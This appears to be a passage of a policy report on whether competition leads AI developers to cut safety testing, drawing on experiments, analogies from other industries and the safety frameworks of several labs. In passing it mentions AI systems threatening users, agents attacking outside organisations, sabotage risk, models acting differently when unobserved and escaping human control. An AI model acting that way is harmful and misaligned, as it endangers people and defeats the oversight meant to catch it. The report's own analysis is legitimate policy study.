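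This result is weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, a rival's unsafe move raises the odds of an unsafe reply by about 33% instead of 83%, and the effect is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. The effect of position is significant in only one of the two full versions of the main analysis, the one that includes each player's first move (p = 0.048; without the first move, p = 0.113). Even in that version, being ahead made players more careful only when both had just moved safely. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their exploratory findings are only associations,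 because each move depends on everything both players did before it.

A more basic limit is that every participant competed, so the experiment cannot show that people took more risk because they had a rival. A comparison group could have played the same rounds for a prize that depended only on each player's own progress. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI accident could harm people outside the race.

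The experiment gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors. If players were reacting to each other, one careless company could make its rivals careless too, and a company that could prove it was being careful might make them more careful.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Fernández Domingos and Han were co-authors, so this was not an independent check on their work. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and people at 56%. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's moves, as it was for the human players, but other models' moves depended more on the cap or on their position in the race.

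Instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time.

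Pham and colleagues do not claim that the game models a frontier developer, and their results are weak evidence of what a company's managers would do. The results would be more relevant if a company let a model decide how much testing to do, because the wording of the model's instructions might then affect safety more than the rivalry did.

### Racing to publish a protein

Science offers a better test because researchers in some fields face much more competition on some projects than on others. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection with scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21%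 fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined whether this reward for speed lowers quality. They estimated how important each protein would have looked before work on it began by predicting its citations from facts such as the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. The more important structures were finished over two months sooner and were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

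Important proteins might be harder to study. Hill and Stein first adjusted for the size of the structures, which changed the result by only about a tenth. They then compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to fear a rival. On the least important proteins, their work was about as good as that of ordinary laboratories. As importance rose, quality fell in both groups, but faster in the ordinary laboratories. The difference between the two declines was 0.4 standard deviations, which is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition.

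One of Hill and Stein's results does not fit so well with the others. Structures that had been in a race took about five months less than those that had not, but were not detectably worse. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which they may feel even when no rival exists, so a list of actual races is a poor measure of that pressure. This is plausible, but it means the estimate of 0.4 relies heavily on comparing teams with different missions.

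Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the others that probably nobody was. Those with an imagined rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but their score on a list of planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. For the more substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment, the reduction was between 5% and 10%. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

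The scientists were answering questions about an imaginary project, and they may not have wanted to admit how many checks they would skip. But if their answers are accurate, people can cut a third of their time while dropping few of their checks, perhaps by working longer hours or putting other projects aside. So a shorter testing period at an AI company is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how much testing the company has cut.

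Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by producing better versions of the same structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The public scores probably made it easier to see which structures needed to be redone, but they did not prevent the rush.

### When customers want a lenient inspector

In some places, private garages carry out the emissions tests that cars must pass by law. Drivers choose the garage and want their cars to pass, but everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

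The second finding may explain the first. A strict garage with several competitors nearby may lose customers to a more lenient one. Bennett and colleagues think the problem is worse where the rules restrict competition on price, because a garage that can't offer a cheaper test can still offer an easier one. Competitors were not assigned to garages at random, so areas with more garages might also differ in the cars people drive. But that would not easily explain why customers whose cars fail leave more often where they have more alternatives.

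Other firms behave better under competition. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. It also reports that firms involved in misconduct later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for firms under competitive pressure. Customers can punish a firm by leaving only if they have somewhere else to go. The threat of losing customers, which made garages lenient, may therefore make other firms careful, depending on what their customers want.

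Accident rates for US airlines continued to fall in the decades after 1978, when the government began to remove its controls on fares and routes. Deregulation exposed airlines to much more competition, and critics worried that they would save money on maintenance. The falling rates don't prove that competition was harmless, because aircraft and air-traffic control were also improving, and flying might have become safer even faster without the added competition. But airlines still had reasons to avoid crashes, because the government continued to regulate safety and an airline that crashes a plane loses the aircraft, faces claims from the victims' families and frightens away passengers.

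### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

| Case | Who checks quality | Who is harmed by poor quality | What rivals compete for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | A public database scores them | Later researchers | Credit for publishing first | Lower quality on the most contested projects |
| Emissions tests | The garage itself | The public | Drivers who want to pass | More lenient tests |
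| Airlines | Government inspectors | Passengers, crew and the airline | Passengers who want cheap, safe flights | No general decline in safety |

Whether customers can see and value safety depends on the kind of failure. They will notice an agent that deletes their files, but not one that would help somebody else build a biological weapon. Some customers, like the drivers who look for an easy test, would prefer weaker safeguards, because filters also block legitimate work and approval steps slow an agent down.

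Liability is at best a partial safeguard, because a developer cannot pay damages larger than its assets. Courts have also not yet decided the suits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users.

Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the safety certificate that an airliner needs before it can carry passengers. Developers do much of their testing themselves, and outside testers such as Apollo Research depend on the developers for access to models and time to test them. The emissions tests show that outside inspectors would not be enough if developers could choose among them. An evaluator that failed too many models might lose its clients to a more lenient one, so a regulator would do better to assign the evaluators or at least check their work.

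The reward for being first is strong, as Anthropic's dependence on its newest models shows. Rivals often catch up within months, but the protein studies suggest that even a limited or temporary reward can affect how people work. Scientists rushed even though a scooped team received, on average, 79% as many citations as the winner.

The number of competitors may matter less than what they do to stand out. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. Neither condition does much to protect AI safety, because the leading developers sell similar general-purpose models to the same customers, and managers are less likely to react emotionally to a small probability of a future disaster than to an identifiable victim.

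Customers notice everyday faults in frontier AI and can leave, which is part of what kept airlines safe. For catastrophic risks, frontier AI is closer to emissions testing, because the harm falls mainly on outsiders and no independent inspector has the power to refuse approval. Another team also couldn't limit the damage by repeating the work a few years later, as one could in structural biology.

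## Have AI companies cut safety testing, reporting or spending?

Frontier developers don't publish how many days they test each model or what share of their computing power goes to safety, so outsiders have to rely on employees, many of them anonymous, on the dates of published reports, and on the companies' own announcements. This evidence suggests that OpenAI tested some models in 2024 and 2025 for far less time than it tested GPT-4, and that Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model in 2025 without a safety report. It also suggests that safety spending rose in the second half of 2026, after agents had attacked outside organisations.

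### Testing time

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using an early version of GPT-4. ChatGPT had come out ten weeks earlier, and Google had announced its own chatbot the previous day. Within about a week, Bing's chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft said long conversations confused the model, and limited them to five questions. Users found this fault so quickly that longer test conversations would probably have revealed it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training. In 2024, Microsoft confirmed that it had tried an early version on users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed it.

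According to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, and the team responsible for catastrophic risks did its tests in a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the pressure to hurry.

A representative of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the schedule was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if it found anything alarming. That plan covered only dangers that the team found that week. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time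 in future. OpenAI also says that more than 70 outside experts helped to assess the model's risks.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the accounts of the eight people who said this. Testers had days for o3, a reasoning model, whereas OpenAI had spent six months on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless", and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

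OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline, because OpenAI spent those six months both testing the model and training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. But the Financial Times reported that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers with only a few days would have to work much more efficiently to find the same abilities.

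By 2026, system cards included results from many different outside testers, but seldom gave the total number of days of testing. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, but ran one of its tests 10,000 times, compared with 100 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automation can make up for a short schedule when the task is to count rare events, but it helps less when the results are hard to interpret. For example, more runs would not show how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

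*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode arguing for a slowdown, claims that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. But Apollo's caution concerned only its own tests, which were just part of the evidence OpenAI had.

OpenAI has since changed how it works with outside testers. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises. The pilot includes discussions with employees and rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days later, OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers.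 It says these requirements slow its releases.

Assessors who are already on site should depend less on the last few days before a launch, but they may still depend on the company in other ways. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports distrust of independent safety groups because some have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of funders.

### Late and missing reports

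The dates on which companies publish system cards are easier to check than testing times. Three releases in 2025 drew particular criticism:

| Model | Release | Safety report | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A short model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; some test results on a web page a month later | It was not a frontier model |
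| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A model card about six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

A company may finish testing before launch and write the report afterwards, so a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. But until the report is published, outsiders can't check the tests, and people are already using the model. Google's explanation is weak because calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the harm a user could do with it. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is more reasonable if the model added little to what its predecessors could do, though OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier.

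The omissions led 60 British politicians to accuse Google in August 2025 of breaking a promise of openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. A developer that published no report would now risk a fine, but developers can still largely decide how to test and how much detail to give.

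### What the transparency and safety indices measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of three indices that compare many companies at once. Academic researchers produce it, and it scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

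Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new questions and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For example, if three newcomers scoring 20 join ten companies scoring 60, the average drops to about 51, even though none of the ten has become more secretive. Some companies' own scores did fall, with Meta's going from 60 to 31, but the questions had changed. The index also covers much besides safety, including where the training data came from.

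The AI Agent Index records what developers disclose about their agents. Its 2025 edition, published in early 2026, examined 30 agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them. This supports the concern that companies sell agents with less public evidence of safety than they provide for the underlying models. But the count is from a single point in time, so it can't show a decline, and companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

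In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a pause in AI development, published safety grades for eight companies. Eight experts judged them on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. No company got above a D on planning for the control of highly capable AI. OpenAI's grade rose from a D+ a year earlier, while the average transparency score fell. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the rise is small and the grades depend on the judges and on indicators that change between editions. But these indices don't support a claim that safety practices declined across the industry in 2025.

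### Computing power, staff and money

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years. People often misremember this as 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. The difference grows with the company:

*20% of 100 units = 20 units; 20 units out of 1,000 = 2%*

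If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, it could keep its promise by giving the team only 2% of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had struggled for computing power (digidai, 2026, *OpenAI 2024-2025*). OpenAI then moved the team's remaining members to other parts of the company.

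OpenAI has disbanded or merged other safety teams. In February 2026, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024, and reassigned its members (Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). In July, its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI combined safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*).

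A company can reorganise its safety teams without cutting safety work. Safety researchers who report to the head of research may find it harder to delay a launch, but they may also find problems sooner if they work alongside the people training the model. OpenAI says it has moved safety work into earlier stages of a model's development. To tell whether effort has fallen, outsiders would need to know how many people did safety work before and after each reorganisation.

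The clearest signs of an increase come from the months after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to the computing power used for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring's share of the company's total computing depends on how much work it covers. If it covered everything, it would use 20 units out of every 120, or about 17%. If it covered a quarter of the original work, it would use 5 out of 105, or just under 5%. In an August interview quoted by thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no figure.

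OpenAI's figures also show that computing with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% after the company introduced new controls, while total computing barely changed (Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The controls apparently mostly led staff to switch to other models. The drop shows that the controls restricted work with the most capable models, but it does not measure computing power that OpenAI gave to safety.

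Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the earlier group came mainly from teams that train and run its models, and that the new group includes some senior technical leaders. This is stronger evidence of effort than an increase in staff with "safety" in their job titles, because Anthropic gave up some of these employees' work on new models. But it doesn't show what share of Anthropic's staff works on safety. Some of the projects also protect the models and the company's research secrets from theft, which Anthropic would also want for commercial reasons.

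No frontier developer appears to publish audited figures over time for its safety spending, staff or computing power. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 19, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so auditors have to check its accounts. But accounting rules require a total for research and development, not a separate figure for safety. Such a figure would also need a definition of safety work, because some of that work also improves the product. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" even within the company, so it was hard to know whether OpenAI had done what it promised.

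### Explanations other than competition

Some models need less testing because they add little to what earlier ones could do. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* found no significant increase in risk over existing models, but OpenAI learned this by testing GPT-4.5, so it couldn't have used the finding to decide how much to test. This explanation for reduced testing fits o3 badly. OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, which is a reason to test o3 for longer.

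The decline of OpenAI's Superalignment team may have had more to do with a power struggle than with competition from rivals. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then changed his mind, and was absent from the company after Altman returned. His vote left the team he co-led badly placed to ask for scarce computing power. The company's broader priorities may also have contributed. Leike blamed them, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described people rushing safety work to meet launch dates.

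David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026. He describes a culture of "perpetual sprints" in which the company releases products and then fixes what goes wrong (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). As far as he knows, none of his colleagues had experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He told the New York Times that alignment had failed because nobody yet knows how to do it, not because of a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, a company could double its safety budget and still not know whether its next model would behave well, though it could delay the release. Robinson left because he thought the pace made it next to impossible to change the culture from inside (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

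People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees. Robinson's account is more persuasive than most because he did the work he criticises, and because Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, agreed with his central point about safety engineering (thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Jacob Coxon made a broader criticism when he left Anthropic in September. In a post, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, but he didn't identify a test that either company had skipped (reproduced in am730, *OpenAI據報擬放慢研發AI 阿特曼冀業界跟隨*).

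### Which decisions can be traced to a rival?

| Decision | Evidence that safety work suffered | Evidence that a rival was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's launch of Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Users found serious faults within days; OpenAI had reportedly advised more training | An executive's email about the value of being first |
| OpenAI's week of tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | Staff accounts; the testing team admits the schedule was tight | The date of the launch; allegations in lawsuits |
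| OpenAI's short tests of o3, 2025 | Eight anonymous people; OpenAI says automation saved time | Sources who cite competition with Meta, Google and xAI |
| Late or missing reports, 2025 | Publication dates | None that is public |
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | Leike's statement and anonymous sources | None that names a rival |

The Microsoft email, which The New York Times quoted in April 2023, is the only internal document among these. In it, Sam Schillace, a senior executive, argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that it would be a fatal error to worry about things Microsoft could fix later. The email shows that at least one senior manager wanted to accept more risk in order to be first, but not that anyone cut a particular test of Bing.

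People who knew about o3's testing said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors. Their accounts are the best evidence that rivalry shortened a frontier developer's tests, but the sources are anonymous, and OpenAI gives another reason for the change. The evidence that rivalry rushed GPT-4o is circumstantial. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and some of the families suing the company allege that it rushed to get ahead of Google. The Washington Post's sources blamed the rush on a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders and did not mention a rival. OpenAI's internal messages could settle the question if the lawsuits get far enough that the company has to hand them over.

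A rival's launch can change what OpenAI's staff work on. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten GPT-5 on important benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" and moved people to ChatGPT, according to *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter. They reportedly came from advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, not from safety. Two months later, ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had also moved resources from long-term research to the models behind ChatGPT, but its research chief rejected that account (The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026)). Some long-term research concerns safety, so safety work may have lost resources too, but the employees' claim is too general to establish that.

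In the same weeks, by contrast, Google held back Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, until it had done more safety evaluations, and released it in December. Google was ahead at the time, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. The delay lasted only a few weeks, so it is weak evidence of what Google would do if safety required giving up its lead.

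## Have companies loosened their written safety rules because of rivals?

Most accounts of hurried testing come from anonymous employees, but anyone can read the safety frameworks that developers publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both say in their frameworks that they might loosen their own requirements because of competitors.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a written safety policy on "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

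Each area has two levels of danger, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the laboratory work on a biological threat without human help.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores and may add slower tests, such as laboratory trials. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

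The company writes these rules, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the rules afterwards.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. In the April 2025 version, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

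1. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
3. OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to show this.

The reasoning behind the clause works best for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT may achieve little. The reasoning works badly for misalignment, because each misaligned model is a separate danger. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 2%, and a rival's carelessness would not lower the 1% risk from OpenAI's model. The clause covers both kinds of danger, so the first condition would have to rule out the cases where the reasoning fails, and OpenAI decides whether that condition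 is met.

The third condition prevents OpenAI from becoming as careless as the rival but allows it to come close. If most developers scored 80 on some scale of protection and one released a model that scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 without breaking this condition.

The framework also has a less noticeable provision about rivals. In its ordinary review of whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions do not apply to this provision.

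OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same revision, though for a different reason. It said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk through other policies.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and began to release it, reserving its full hacking abilities for a small group.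 The 2025 rules allow this if OpenAI has adequate safeguards, which OpenAI again judges for itself.

It is unclear whether the clause on rivals will remain after the rewrite. The new safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 don't settle this, because a company can add reviews and still keep an exception for when competitors are careless.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic added an exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

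Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, made the behaviour of other developers central. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it cannot commit to doing alone. The two can differ a great deal. For models that could help well-resourced groups create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make the models very hard for even those groups to steal or misuse. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses, and policy advice for governments.

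Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. The term covers models that could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic judges this by whether AI would double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
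| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A close rival that cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |
| Not enough evidence about rivals | Its best judgement |

The second promise doesn't apply if even one company is careless. If five rivals each have an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, the chance that all five can is only 33%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each. Anthropic has since clarified in the policy's version history (2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company can do that without a policy, so the clarification adds no restraint.

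Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Other developers have also made their rules depend on rivals. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Even a dangerous model might not cross such a threshold if it added nothing to what a rival had already released.

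### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one AI developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. In its view, the least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In the example of the two labs, one lab's care cut the risk of disaster from 35% to 20%, even though that lab usually lost. A lone pause would increase the risk only if the careful lab's absence from the frontier made its rival much more dangerous, raising the risk from 20% to more than 35%. That could happen if the rival relied on the careful lab's safety research or copied its precautions. It is less plausible if the rival would ignore both, and Anthropic describes that kind of rival in its argument.

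In the days after the new policy came out, a rival quickly took business that Anthropic had given up, which supports part of Anthropic's argument. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic's refusal may also have won it customers, since its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

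Critics reply that a promise to be careful only when rivals are careful, or far behind, stops applying when the temptation to rush is strongest. The timing of the change gives this objection some force, because Anthropic replaced its strictest rules just as they were becoming harder to satisfy. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, it said that its newest model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. This would not necessarily have led to a pause, and Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

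Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer saw any value in AI companies' safety promises. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race by resisting regulation. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

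In the stag hunt, a believable promise to match a rival's care can still be useful, because it can give both labs the confidence to be careful. It can even work better than an unconditional promise, because a lab that rushes then risks its rival rushing too. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its promise to match careful rivals would encourage more care if developers had a common standard and outside inspectors to apply it.

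Competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practices. The frameworks contain a little independent evidence. OpenAI notes that two kinds of report in its 2025 framework parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. GovAI adds that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, the practices that spread in these cases were mostly reports and procedures, which burden a company far less than stopping work on its best model.

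### Rules that became stricter

Version 3.0 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones, and explain why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. If a report on highly capable models leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment.

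Anthropic also made it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to rivals. If its justification rests partly on the danger from other companies' models, its report must compare its precautions with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the justification relies heavily on that argument, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the company's public mission. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

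The first results suggest that outside reviewers can learn things that a company's public report leaves out. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level at which its threshold for automated research begins. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Competition limited what the public could learn, because Anthropic had withheld information that might help other developers move faster.

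OpenAI's new rules apply earlier in development than most of its 2025 rules. Under them, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. These measures address the failures behind the Hugging Face attack, which happened before any public release.

Most of these duties are still voluntary. Both companies have separate documents to show that they comply with the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policies, says the company's compliance document is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding rules on the internal use of models. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could relax its voluntary rules on internal use without changing what it has told regulators it will do.

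### Has a company used one of these clauses?

No developer appears to have announced that it lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause, and OpenAI would have to acknowledge doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". The texts therefore show that competition has changed what companies promise, but not that any company has released a dangerous model because of a rival.

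Anthropic's policy could affect its decisions without anyone invoking it. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, so it could go ahead without suspending a promise or announcing that it had. It would have to mention rivals in a risk report only if it used them to justify going ahead. Outsiders could see the policy's effect only if they knew that Anthropic would have paused under its old rules.

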